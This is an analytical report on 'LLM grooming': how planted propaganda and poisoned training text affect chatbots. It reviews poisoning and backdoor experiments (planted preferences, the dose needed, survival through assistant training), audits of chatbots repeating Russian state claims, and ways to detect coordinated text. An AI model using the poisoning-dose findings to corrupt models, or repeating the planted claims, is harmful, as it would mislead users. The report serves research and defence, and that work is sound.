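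Zhang and colleagues found lasting effects in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether a planted preference survives. The two teams used different assistant training and different planted text, and neither tested the effect of each separately. Graf and colleagues' result is still encouraging for developers because it suggests that ordinary assistant training can remove a planted preference without anyone looking for it. But the result covers only preferences between companies that the models didn't already strongly favour or disfavour, and the assistant training examples may simply have taught the models to make more even-handed comparisons.

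### Number of documents or share of the corpus?

Researchers measure the amount of planted text either as an absolute count of documents or tokens, or as a share of the whole corpus. The choice greatly affects predictions about large models. If planting a behaviour takes 250 documents in a corpus of any size, an attacker's task gets easier as developers collect more pages, because there are more places to plant text. If it takes 0.1% of the corpus, the task gets harder, because the attacker has to plant more text as the corpus grows.

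The absolute amount of planted text clearly fits the results for the gibberish backdoor, and it fits those for Graf and colleagues' base models better than the share of training data does. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on somewhat under 300,000 planted tokens, and their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. When the share was 0.001% for both models, they shifted by 3.0 and 11.1 points. But larger models also learn more from each example, so their size may explain part of this pattern.

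These preferences had no trigger, but they still may not show that the 250-document result applies to opinions. Few web pages directly compare Citroën with Renault for driving on rough roads, so m in the formula was probably close to zero here as well. The preferences also levelled off at around 20 added points. Increasing the planted text for the largest model from 5.2 million to 52 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

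For a subject that many people write about, the most sensible measure is the planted text's share of the text on that subject. Its share of the whole corpus is a rough substitute that can mislead in either direction. A thousand articles about a Ukrainian village could be most of what a corpus contains about it, while a thousand about the war would be a tiny share of the text on the war. Measuring by subject would explain why state news may matter more in languages with little text online. This measure remains a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied the amount of opposing text while holding the planted text constant.

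Official Chinese news is the largest known dose by any of the three measures. Text matching it appears in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Its share of tokens is lower, because most of those documents contain only passages of official wording, but it may still be above the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues planted.

### Real campaigns, larger models and contested subjects

The planted texts in these experiments were much more repetitive than real propaganda. Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 different questions to fill 100 million tokens, so the models must have trained on each dialogue hundreds of times. Pravda's articles cover thousands of subjects. The archived pages from its English site are at most about 0.002% of a crawl. That is more than the lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' tests, but only a small part of those pages would concern any one claim. The Llama 2 experiment used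 real scripted news, but as the only new text in a final stage of training.

None of the experiments came near the scale of the largest commercial models. The biggest corpus in Souly and colleagues' 250-document study had 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's developers selected 23 times as many for pretraining. Llama 3.1 405B, the model in DFRLab's audit, has 31 times as many parameters as the study's largest model. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which would help an attacker, but commercial developers do far more assistant training than these researchers did. It is hard to predict which would matter more.

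There is a little evidence on subjects where a lot of existing text opposes the planted claim. Medical misinformation is one such subject, and Zhang and colleagues' false comparisons include Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. But people rarely write that Everest is taller than Mont Blanc, so even when a fact is well known, few sentences may directly contradict the false version. Zhang and colleagues also report only how many comparisons shifted overall, so the model's answers may have changed on obscure facts but not on well-known ones. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of misinformation in later rounds of pretraining, describes it as unclear whether repeated falsehoods can overwrite facts that a model has already learned.

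These studies did not test a political dispute, which is a different case because the opposing text is abundant, explicit and often organised. A fair test would plant claims about several disputes, with known amounts of text on each side, and measure the models before and after assistant training. Commercial developers could do this at full scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, in different amounts, and check what survives to the end of training. To study propaganda, planting a few harmless false opinions would be more informative than planting another secret phrase.

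## Do chatbots repeat planted claims, and is training the cause?

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial chatbot to see how it would answer without a suspect text, so researchers audit its answers instead. They ask it about claims or subjects that matter to a government, then count how many answers repeat that government's claims or cite its publications. Six audits of Russian claims and sources, published between March 2025 and November 2026, produced figures from 4% to 71%. Most of that range comes from differences in what the researchers asked and counted.

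### The six audits

Four of the audits started from specific claims. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the Pravda network, a group of sites that copy pro-Russian news in bulk. If it worded each claim in its usual three ways, it collected 450 answers. In March 2025 it reported that 33% of the answers repeated the claims, and took this as a sign of LLM grooming. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested that conclusion with 13 prompts, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's, and found far less repetition.

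Demos, a British think tank, used 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation that presents itself as a human rights group. According to lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report on the study, the Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin set up the foundation in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover.

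The other two audits used questions on broader subjects and examined which sources the answers cited. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), covered the war in Ukraine. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) covered Latvia's parliamentary election. It comes from the Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga, a NATO-accredited military organisation.

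| Audit | Systems and questions | Answers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, 15 false claims | Probably 450 | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Four chatbots, 13 prompts | 416 | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Same answers | | | Linked to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Four chatbots, 15 questions in five languages | 300 | Cited a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
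| Demos, July 2026 | Five models, 50 claims in three languages | 3,000 | Used the foundation's material in a way that could spread propaganda | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, subjects with little mainstream coverage | 128 each | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Four AI search assistants, election questions | 18,263 | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

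### Repeating, citing and agreeing

The Global Disinformation Index has the highest figures partly because it defines repetition broadly. It asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russian state media had reported this on 19 July 2026, and the Index says it did not happen. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. The Index classes an answer like this as repeating the claim with a warning.

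Claude repeated a contested claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Of those answers, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented the claim as true, so Claude stated a contested claim as fact in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. These are still high rates, but the subjects were chosen to be difficult. The sample may also be narrow. The Index asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got answers ranging from "no evidence" to a plain yes. If it asked every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions.

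An assistant can cite a hostile source without repeating a planted claim. StratCom counts the Russian foreign ministry as a hostile source, but a good answer about Russia's position might well cite it, and StratCom's summary describes the answers as generally factual. Its stronger criticism is that the assistants rarely explained what the sources were. According to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, 773 answers drew on selected Russian state outlets, but only 42 named the outlet in the main text.

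The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gave a higher figure in March 2026, saying that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses" about global conflicts. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the finding as a measure of how often AI platforms cite state-aligned media. If so, the 57% could include answers that cite a state broadcaster to contradict it.

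A chatbot that often cites a propaganda site does not necessarily repeat its claims. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Microsoft's Copilot gave almost all of the 34 answers with Pravda links, but Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

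Demos's result depends on which answers the researchers counted as potentially spreading propaganda. They put 16.6% of answers in that group. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without saying that the information came from a sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or refuted the claims. Counting the first two groups together would raise the result to 47.5%.

Refusals can also change a result considerably. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that NewsGuard's figure for false claims on news topics rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Excluding refusals, 26% of the 2024 answers (18 of every 69) contained false claims, so about half of the increase came from chatbots answering questions they had previously declined. This is approximate, because the chatbots may have refused the questions they would have done worst on.

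Some audits count a refusal as a failure. In NewsGuard's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap came mainly from the Chinese chatbots refusing to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, which is censorship rather than repetition of a planted claim.

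### One chatbot, three sets of questions

Copilot's results show how much the choice of questions matters. Alyukov and colleagues ran each prompt eight times per chatbot, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Three prompts covered broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, five came from NewsGuard's report, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, some of them about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. If Copilot gave all 34 of the answers with Pravda links, its results were:

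| Prompts | Copilot's answers | Answers with a Pravda link | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three widely debunked claims | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Five from NewsGuard's report | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Five matching obscure Pravda stories | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The true rates in the last two rows may be slightly lower, because other chatbots gave a few of the links. An auditor would have found that Copilot never cites Pravda if they had asked only about famous falsehoods, and that it does so half the time if they had asked only about obscure stories. The published figure of 8% is an average across all the prompts and all four chatbots, and the other three hardly cited Pravda.

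How often chatbots cite Russian state sources depends on a question's wording as well as its subject. Maristany de las Casas wrote three questions on each subject: a neutral one, a biased one that assumed a pro-Russian view, and a malicious one that demanded sources for that view. For example, the neutral question about refugees asked how European states support them, and the malicious one asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. ChatGPT cited them nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok's rate hardly changed.

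NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading and malicious prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some users want support for what they already believe and propagandists use chatbots to write false stories. This is a good reason to test such prompts, but an average rate that includes them doesn't show how often an ordinary user should expect a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for judging answers, and that it counted some claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

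### Languages and model versions

Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but did not test Russian. StratCom tested Russian and found that Russian-language answers about Latvia cited hostile-state sources more than eight times as often as Latvian-language answers. Defence24 reported that, in a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, the rate was 20.9% in Russian and no more than 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali.

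Chatbots can also cite state sources when asked questions in Mandarin. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, it cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had. Asked the same question, Copilot cited a site that reportedly belongs to a network controlled by the Chinese government. Two answers are too few to show whether chatbots do worse in Mandarin than in English.

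Chatbot rankings change from one audit to the next. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), Latvian journalists put four questions to five free chatbots and found Gemini the "cleanest". Gemini also cited the fewest Russian state sources in ISD's test, partly because it refused some of the biased and malicious questions. A year later, StratCom found such sources in 57.5% of Gemini's Russian-language answers about Latvia, the highest rate of the four assistants. Claude's rate was 41.4% and Google AI Overviews' was 20%. OpenAI Search had the lowest rate, 16.8%, although ChatGPT had the highest in ISD's test. The companies had released new models between audits, but the audits also used different languages and subjects, so nobody can say how much of the reversal came from the models.

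Newer models have had mixed results. NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), and the chatbots mostly pushed back against false claims spread by foreign states. Summaries at the top of search results did less well but also pushed back in most cases. Less than two months later, the Global Disinformation Index published its figures of about 70%.

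### Do data voids explain the results?

A data void is a topic on which little reliable text exists, so a few poor sources can dominate. Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, rather than LLM grooming, explain why chatbots sometimes cite Pravda. They reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. The links appeared only for narrow claims that mainstream outlets had not covered, which suggests that the chatbots searched for information and found nothing better.

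The pattern fits grooming almost as well, because a campaign that publishes huge amounts of text should succeed most where the fewest other sources cover the same topic, whether its text reaches the chatbot through search or through training. The researchers also wrote five of the prompts to match particular Pravda stories, so it is unsurprising that those prompts turned up Pravda pages.

They think Pravda is unlikely to be exploiting data voids on purpose, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is reasonable evidence about the operators' aims, but such indiscriminate copying will still fill many data voids. A data void therefore explains why a particular question is vulnerable, but it is little evidence of whether anyone meant to exploit it.

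In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), a NewsGuard staff member who co-wrote its March 2025 report, also describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. The two sides mostly agree about where chatbots fail, but disagree about how often they do and whether to call it grooming.

StratCom's results need a different explanation, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. According to Defence24, they appeared in 54.3% of answers about history, language and national minorities. There is plenty of Russian-language text about the treatment of Russian speakers in Latvia, but Russian institutions and media have been producing much of it for decades. At least one hostile-state source appeared in 80% of answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights.

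### StratCom's change of mind

StratCom's director, Jānis Sārts, initially said in September 2026 that there had most likely been a targeted effort to poison language models before the Latvian election, according to jauns.lv's *Sārts brīdina*. His centre had asked several models more than 50 questions and found that Russian propaganda influenced up to 40% of the answers in Russian. He concluded that Latvia was a target because a test in another country, which he did not name, had shown no such influence.

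The full study, published in November, undermined both parts of this argument. The comparison with Sweden found a high rate for questions in Russian, so the effect was not limited to Latvia. The rate also did not rise as the election approached, though it probably would have if someone had been flooding the web with election material. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues concluded that how the assistants retrieved sources mattered more than coordinated interference.

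The Pravda network accounted for 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile sources, or 1%. ISD's test found only two Pravda links. Most of the sources were openly Russian, such as the foreign ministry, Sputnik and Ruwiki, a Russian online encyclopedia. StratCom's conclusion is more credible because it contradicts what the centre's director told the press. But a steady rate does not rule out a campaign that began years earlier, and Russia has long tried to influence Russian speakers abroad.

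### Search or training?

Most of these results are about search. ISD and StratCom counted links, so their figures measure retrieval directly. The claim about Volnoye was only a few weeks old at the time of the Index's test, so it was almost certainly too recent for either model's training data. DeepSeek's source on the Taiwanese petition was from May 2026. In *AI Manipulation*, Carl Miller, a co-author of the Demos report, says the method it describes works "without touching the model at all".

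Training may still affect the answers a model gives when it searches the web, because the model often writes the search query and selects from the results. The gap between Chinese and English answers in the *Nature* study also suggests that training text can make a model answer differently depending on the language.

The answers most likely to reflect training are those that agree with a false claim but cite no source for it. Gemini's 14 answers supporting false claims are candidates, since it hardly ever linked to Pravda. But it may have used other sites, accepted what the question assumed, or invented an answer. Alyukov and colleagues consider invention unlikely because several chatbots supported the same claims. Models trained on the same web pages would also be likely to do so. A missing link doesn't prove that a chatbot didn't search, either. The Index found that Claude sometimes searched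 the web without citing sources.

The Index also tried blocking sources by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, while the number that agreed with the claim went from 10 to 13. The Index rightly says that 34 answers are too few to show a difference. If a larger test showed that blocking has no effect on agreement, there would be at least three possible reasons: other sites carry the same claims, the model tends to accept the premise of a question, or it learned the claims in training.

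A better test would vary both whether the chatbot can search the web and whether the claim first appeared before or after the model's training data ended. The table shows what could lead the model to repeat a false claim in each combination.

| Claim first appeared | Web search on | Web search off |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training data ends | Search, training or guessing | Training or guessing |
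| After the training data ends | Search or guessing | Guessing |

"Guessing" includes inventing an answer and agreeing with a leading question. If R is the share of answers that repeat a claim, the effect of training would be roughly

R(before, search off) − R(after, search off)

and the effect of search would be

R(after, search on) − R(after, search off)

The two groups of claims would have to be equally obscure and believable, and researchers would have to ask each question many times. With search off, the chatbot would need to have no other access to the web. None of the results above comes from such a comparison.

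Even clear evidence that a model learned a claim in training would not show whose text it learned the claim from. It might have learned it from Pravda, from the TASS article that Pravda copied, or from text by people who believed the claim. Only someone with access to the training corpus could hope to tell these sources apart.

### Models that cannot search

Search cannot explain differences between models that have no access to the web. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared four such models that anyone can download. One was Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters. The other three are versions of Gemma that other developers trained further: Lapa for Ukrainian users, Saiga for Russian users, and MamayLM, which the Bulgarian institute INSAIT built for Ukraine.

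The researchers chose ten disputes, including whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, whether Russia's annexation of Crimea was legitimate and whether Ukraine's government is a "Nazi regime". Each model had to divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian one. The prompts were in English, Ukrainian and Russian, with one version asking for detailed analysis and the other for a quick reply.

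In the analytical prompts in Russian, the Ukrainian model Lapa gave the factual position an average of 50.5%, compared with 70% for Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for the Russian model Saiga. This was the opposite of the expected result, which was that the Ukrainian model would resist Russian claims and the Russian model would accept them. On the "Nazi regime" question, Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Their answers listed much the same facts, but Saiga's called the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa's treated them as a legitimate historical view.

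Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's extra training text was mostly literature and everyday Ukrainian, whereas Saiga's contained political journalism and replies to propaganda. This is a guess, since they examined neither collection. They have better support for their broader point that adapting a model to a country's language doesn't guarantee that it will reject the other side's claims. But MamayLM was also built for Ukraine and scored 27 points higher than Lapa, so the weakness seems specific to Lapa rather than common to Ukrainian models.

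The percentages are also an unreliable measure of how a model would answer a user. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was much stronger but gave it only 35%. With the quick prompt, it gave the same position 75%. On Crimea, all four models gave exactly 75%, and two produced identical text. The researchers attribute this agreement to the large amount of legal writing about Crimea. However, all four models share a starting point, so the identical answers may come unchanged from Gemma.

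The study shows that training can change a model's answers about Russian claims even when the model doesn't search the web. It doesn't show that planted text caused the change, and its most surprising result is evidence against the simplest version of that idea, that more Russian text makes a model more pro-Russian.

### The estimate of 500,000 answers a month

All of these rates are shares of test answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to work out how many real answers are affected. It estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. For each country, it multiplies five numbers:

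population × u × s × q × r

Here u is the share of people who use chatbots for news, from a Reuters survey. The project assumes each of them makes one visit a month. Ukraine's share of news interest, s, comes from Google Trends. The average number of prompts per visit, q, comes from a study of general chatbot use, and r is ISD's rate of 18%.

ISD's 18% gives equal weight to neutral, biased and malicious questions. The true mix is unknown, but malicious questions, such as requests for evidence that refugees are planning assassinations, probably make up far less than a third of what ordinary users ask. Using the 11% for neutral questions instead lowers the estimate to about 308,000.

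The project also set out to measure exposure to "groomed outputs", but the 18% counts answers that cite any source attributed to the Russian state, even if the answer disputes the source's claims. Most of these sources publish openly. Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives 2.8 million answers about Ukraine. ISD found two Pravda links in 300 answers. If the same proportion held in real use, Pravda links would appear in at most about 19,000 answers a month. Two links are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows how much the total depends on what counts as influence.

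The use of Google Trends is another weakness, because it measures a search's popularity relative to the other searches being compared, not as a share of all searches. In its own example, the project counts a topic scoring 50 beside another scoring 100 as a third of all searches, which is true only if people search for nothing else. Leaving topics out of the comparison would make Ukraine's share too large. People may also ask chatbots about different subjects than they search for on Google.

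Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The project points out that someone who uses chatbots for news is likely to do so more than once a month. It also says that questions about the war may not contain the word "Ukraine", and that news may lead to more follow-up questions than other subjects.

The figures for Germany allow a rough check. The project gives 126,710 affected answers a month there and implies that about 4% of Germans, or some 3.3 million people, use chatbots for news. Dividing the affected answers by 0.18 gives about 704,000 answers about Ukraine a month, or one question from each of these people roughly every five months. That is a reasonable assumption, and the real number of questions could well be higher.

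The project nonetheless calls its total a "conservative baseline" and lists only reasons it might be too low. Since there are errors in both directions, the total is better read as a guess that many people see Russian state sources in chatbot answers. It does not measure how many are misled. Alyukov and colleagues warn that overstating such campaigns is also harmful, because Russian operators exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

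### What the developers say

OpenAI objected to one of Demos's examples, in which its GPT-4.1 Mini model cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice when asked about an invented story that Ukraine uses dead soldiers' remains in meat products. According to lasi.lv, OpenAI replied that the model was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as a measure of ChatGPT, but the result is still relevant because other companies build products on the models OpenAI offers to developers.

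OpenAI also said it has teams working to limit unreliable sources and covert influence operations. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT uses a wide range of public sources, cites them openly and filters out harmful content. Mistral said it takes disinformation seriously and continues to invest in detecting it. Anthropic said it has a team to identify and limit foreign influence operations. Google and xAI had not commented by the time of the report.

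The reported replies don't indicate whether the false answers came from search or from training. The companies could find out far more easily than outsiders, because they can see what each chatbot retrieved, run the same model without search, and look for the claims in their training data.

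## How does coordinated text differ from ordinary bias, and can the two be told apart?

A developer who traces a chatbot's false answer to its training data still has to find out whether a campaign planted the claim or ordinary writers believed it. The wording is seldom enough to tell, because honest people repeat propaganda and campaigns also publish many true statements. The table compares the four kinds of text by how they come about and what outsiders can observe.

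| | Text aimed at models | Covert or paid text aimed at people | State-controlled press | Uncoordinated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | To change what chatbots say | To change what readers believe, or to sell that service | To promote the government's account, alongside routine news | No shared aim |
| Common direction | An operator or client | A company, client or organised group | Officials, or editors who answer to them | None, though writers share habits and sources |
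| Known share of a corpus | A few thousandths of a percent of a crawl at most | Unknown | 0.18% of English pages in 2025, far more in some languages | Nearly everything else |
| Concentration | The client's subjects, sometimes in dozens of languages | Single products, people or events | Politics, and languages with little text online | Usually broad, but extreme in some small languages |
| Traces | Contracts, leaked plans, shared page code | Emails, court records, linked accounts | Known web addresses, identical wording on one day | Individual edit histories, no central paperwork |
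| Reaction to countermeasures | Can reword text or open new sites | Can use new accounts or middlemen | Can reappear on other sites, but has mostly ignored AI developers | No joint reaction, though individuals may adapt |

Only the first two rows reliably separate uncoordinated text from the rest. One hobbyist wrote a third of the Scots Wikipedia, so heavy concentration of authorship does not prove there was a campaign. The share of covert text is unknown because successfully concealed texts cannot be counted.

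### Share of the corpus, the language and the subject

By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English site, according to DFRLab. The October 2026 crawl from Common Crawl has 2.16 billion pages. If one crawl of that size contained all the Pravda pages, their share would be

40,000 / 2,160,000,000 ≈ 0.002%

This overstates the share, because the pages built up over several crawls. 40,000 pages would be about 0.000016% of the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers started from.

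| Text | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X's 294 pages | One monthly crawl | 0.00001% |
| Pravda's English pages | One monthly crawl | 0.002% |
| State-controlled media, 2025 | English pages in FineWeb | 0.18% |
| Official Chinese wording | Chinese documents in CulturaX | 1.64% |
| State-controlled media | Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion | 10.4% |
| Official Chinese wording | Chinese documents that mention Party plenums | 24% |

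The first two rows compare pages with a raw archive in all languages, while the others use filtered corpora in one language. If about half of a crawl is in English, Pravda's share of the English pages would be closer to 0.004%. State-controlled media would still have roughly 50 times as many pages.

A share of the whole corpus is an average over subjects:

overall share = Σ wₜsₜ

Here wₜ is the fraction of the corpus about subject t, and sₜ is the planted fraction of the text on that subject. Suppose a crawl of 2 billion pages includes 2,000 about a minor dispute, and a campaign wrote 1,000 of them. The campaign supplies half of the text a model could learn from about the dispute, but only 0.00005% of the crawl. An audit that reported only the second figure would miss the problem. The same campaign would hardly matter on a subject with a million pages.

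How one-sided the available text is can also depend on its language. Li and colleagues sorted factual statements from state-controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets into topics. In English, more than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics contained statements from the Russian side only, whereas 236 of the 247 topics in Russian and Ukrainian contained statements from both sides. A model that learned about the two countries from these outlets would get a much more one-sided account in English. Real corpora also contain other news, which would reduce the imbalance on well-covered subjects.

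### How many independent sources are there?

A thousand articles that agree may contain little more evidence than a handful. Suppose n texts each estimate some quantity with an error of variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, they are identical. The variance of the average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent texts would give σ²/n. The n correlated texts are therefore worth only as many independent ones as the effective sample size:

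n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 texts and ρ = 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about 10 independent texts. Publishing more of the same hardly helps, since a million such texts are also equivalent to about 10. If ρ is 0.5, 1,000 texts are equivalent to about two.

This is only an analogy for training. Articles are not numerical estimates, and nobody has measured ρ for the text in a corpus. More importantly, a statistician who knew that 1,000 articles came from one press office would give them less weight, but in pretraining each article still adds its own tokens to the sum that training reduces. The model's tendencies therefore depend more on the number of articles than on how much evidence they contain, which is what the effective sample size describes. A campaign benefits from this extra influence, and deduplication only partly removes it.

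Ordinary text is correlated too. Journalists read one another, encyclopedia editors cite the same books, and nearly everyone leaves out what readers already know. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cage, Herve and Viaud (2019) found that only 33% of the French online news content they studied from 2013 was original. A high correlation (ρ) therefore can't distinguish a campaign from ordinary news coverage.

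Planted text can also become ordinary text when other people cite it. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro Russia Pravda network* examined pages on 919 sites that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Just over 80% of the citations reviewed treated the articles as credible, and fewer than 5% explained that the network was part of a Russia-aligned operation. About 40% of the pages had Russia or Ukraine in the headline. Most of these writers presumably had no connection with the network, so an audit by author would count their pages as uncoordinated even though their claims depended on a single source.

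Adding state media from the other side is a poor substitute for reporting that is independent of both governments. Li and colleagues tested chatbots that search for sources, asking about 251 disputed territories. The chatbots' answers differed less between languages when they could retrieve state media from every country with a claim than when they retrieved one country's media. But answers based on the mixed sources also agreed least with Wikipedia. The test involved search rather than training, and Wikipedia can be wrong about a border.

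### Does someone choose the direction, and adapt when blocked?

If concentration and correlation don't separate the two, perhaps the difference is that a campaign has someone who chooses its message and changes tactics when blocked. The first part of this claim is well supported. Leaked instructions show that CopyCop, the pro-Russian network of imitation news sites, asked a language model to condemn Macron and write positively about Putin. Its operators could swap the two names and publish the opposite message the next day. Nobody could reverse the left-leaning balance of political text on the web that way, because it comes from millions of separate decisions.

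However, some organised text is not meant to lead readers to a particular conclusion. Paper mills and the Orangemoody network, which sold Wikipedia articles, were centrally managed but had no such aim.

The evidence on adaptation is more mixed. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of an American think tank called the German Marshall Fund, found in *New Information Laundromat tool used to analyze how RT.com skirts sanctions* that RT's articles kept reaching Europeans and Americans by other routes after the EU sanctioned the broadcaster and platforms banned it. ISD's *Information Laundromat tool detects banned Russian propaganda across hundreds of websites* (2024) reports that these routes included mirror sites, which are copies of a site at another address. A mirror of a banned site is a clear response to the ban. The Alliance also found nearly identical copies of RT articles on imitation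 local news sites and on sites about spirituality and men's interests. The owners of those sites may have been working with RT, or may have wanted free articles to put advertisements beside.

Other coordinated publishers did not adapt. The Chinese PR firms known as Glassbridge built pages that Common Crawl's software could not read, and there is no sign that they noticed. China's Publicity Department wrote most of its scripts in CulturaX before ChatGPT existed, so it had no chatbot training filters to get around. Many people also adapt without belonging to a campaign. Spammers redesign their pages when Google changes its rankings, and a banned Wikipedia editor can open a new account.

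Knowing how a publisher adapts helps predict what it will do next, but adaptation is a poor test of whether text is coordinated. A better test is whether someone chose the direction of the text's slant, though outsiders can rarely observe that choice. They may see its effects if dozens of outlets change their account of an event on the same day and no new facts explain the change.

### Near-duplicate text

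The simplest way to look for a common source is to search for the same words. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates discussion on the messaging service Telegram during a crisis, tests five kinds of detection software. They look for:

- identical text on two channels within an hour
- the same link on two channels within an hour
- posts in the same two-minute intervals more often than the channels' activity would predict
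- posts with very similar wording within six hours
- posts with very similar meaning within six hours, including English and Russian versions of one message

The methods that compare pairs of channels adjust the score for how much each channel posts. If two channels have c matching pairs of posts, and published n₁ and n₂ original posts, the strength of their connection is c/√(n₁n₂). Twenty matches give a score of 0.5 if each channel published 40 posts, but 0.005 if each published 4,000, in which case the matches are much easier to explain by coincidence.

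News-agency copy causes the most obvious false alarms. An agency sells one report to many newspapers, which may all print it within minutes. Cage and colleagues found that other outlets reproduced a quarter of news stories online in under four minutes. A detector with a one-hour window would link many independent newsrooms. *TeleTwin* leaves out forwarded Telegram messages because they visibly credit the original channel, and an auditor could likewise leave out articles that credit an agency. This exclusion wouldn't help with a press release that a newspaper prints as its own reporting.

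Investigators often use the Information Laundromat, a free tool that the Alliance for Securing Democracy developed with ISD and the University of Amsterdam. A guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network says that sites with at least 70% similarity are likely to be of most interest. The tool's own instructions, *The Information Laundromat*, are more cautious and warn that it produces false positives and cannot fully account for the context or intent behind a match.

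A match rate is more informative when compared with the rate at ordinary publishers. For example, the overlap that Icard and colleagues found among CopyCop's articles would mean little without their finding that it was four times the rate at a mainstream publisher. But a low match rate doesn't rule out coordination, because language models make text easy to reword.

### Synchronised timing

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, found a false positive in research on coordinated timing and sharing. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues examined Twitter accounts run by different governments and reported deliberate cooperation among 13 states, but it had no comparison group of ordinary users. Pantè and colleagues added people who discussed the same subjects at the same time, and ran 197 tests on pairs of states. None showed significantly more interaction or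 similarity than the ordinary users did.

One of the most suspicious pairings had been Qatar with Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. After the researchers accounted for ordinary users, a difference at least as large as the one observed had a 49% probability of arising by chance for retweets and 44% for replies. Egypt and the Emirates were in a bitter dispute with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, so some of the replies may well have been arguments. The new result removes the evidence that states cooperated, though it doesn't prove that none did.

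Whether a hidden group is detectable at all depends on its size. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, work this out for accounts that act on the same posts, links or hashtags. For each pair, they calculate p, the probability that two independent accounts would act so close together in time. The pair's score is −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. Let μ be the average score within a coordinated group of k accounts among n. For a small group, no test is reliable if μ is below about

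√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

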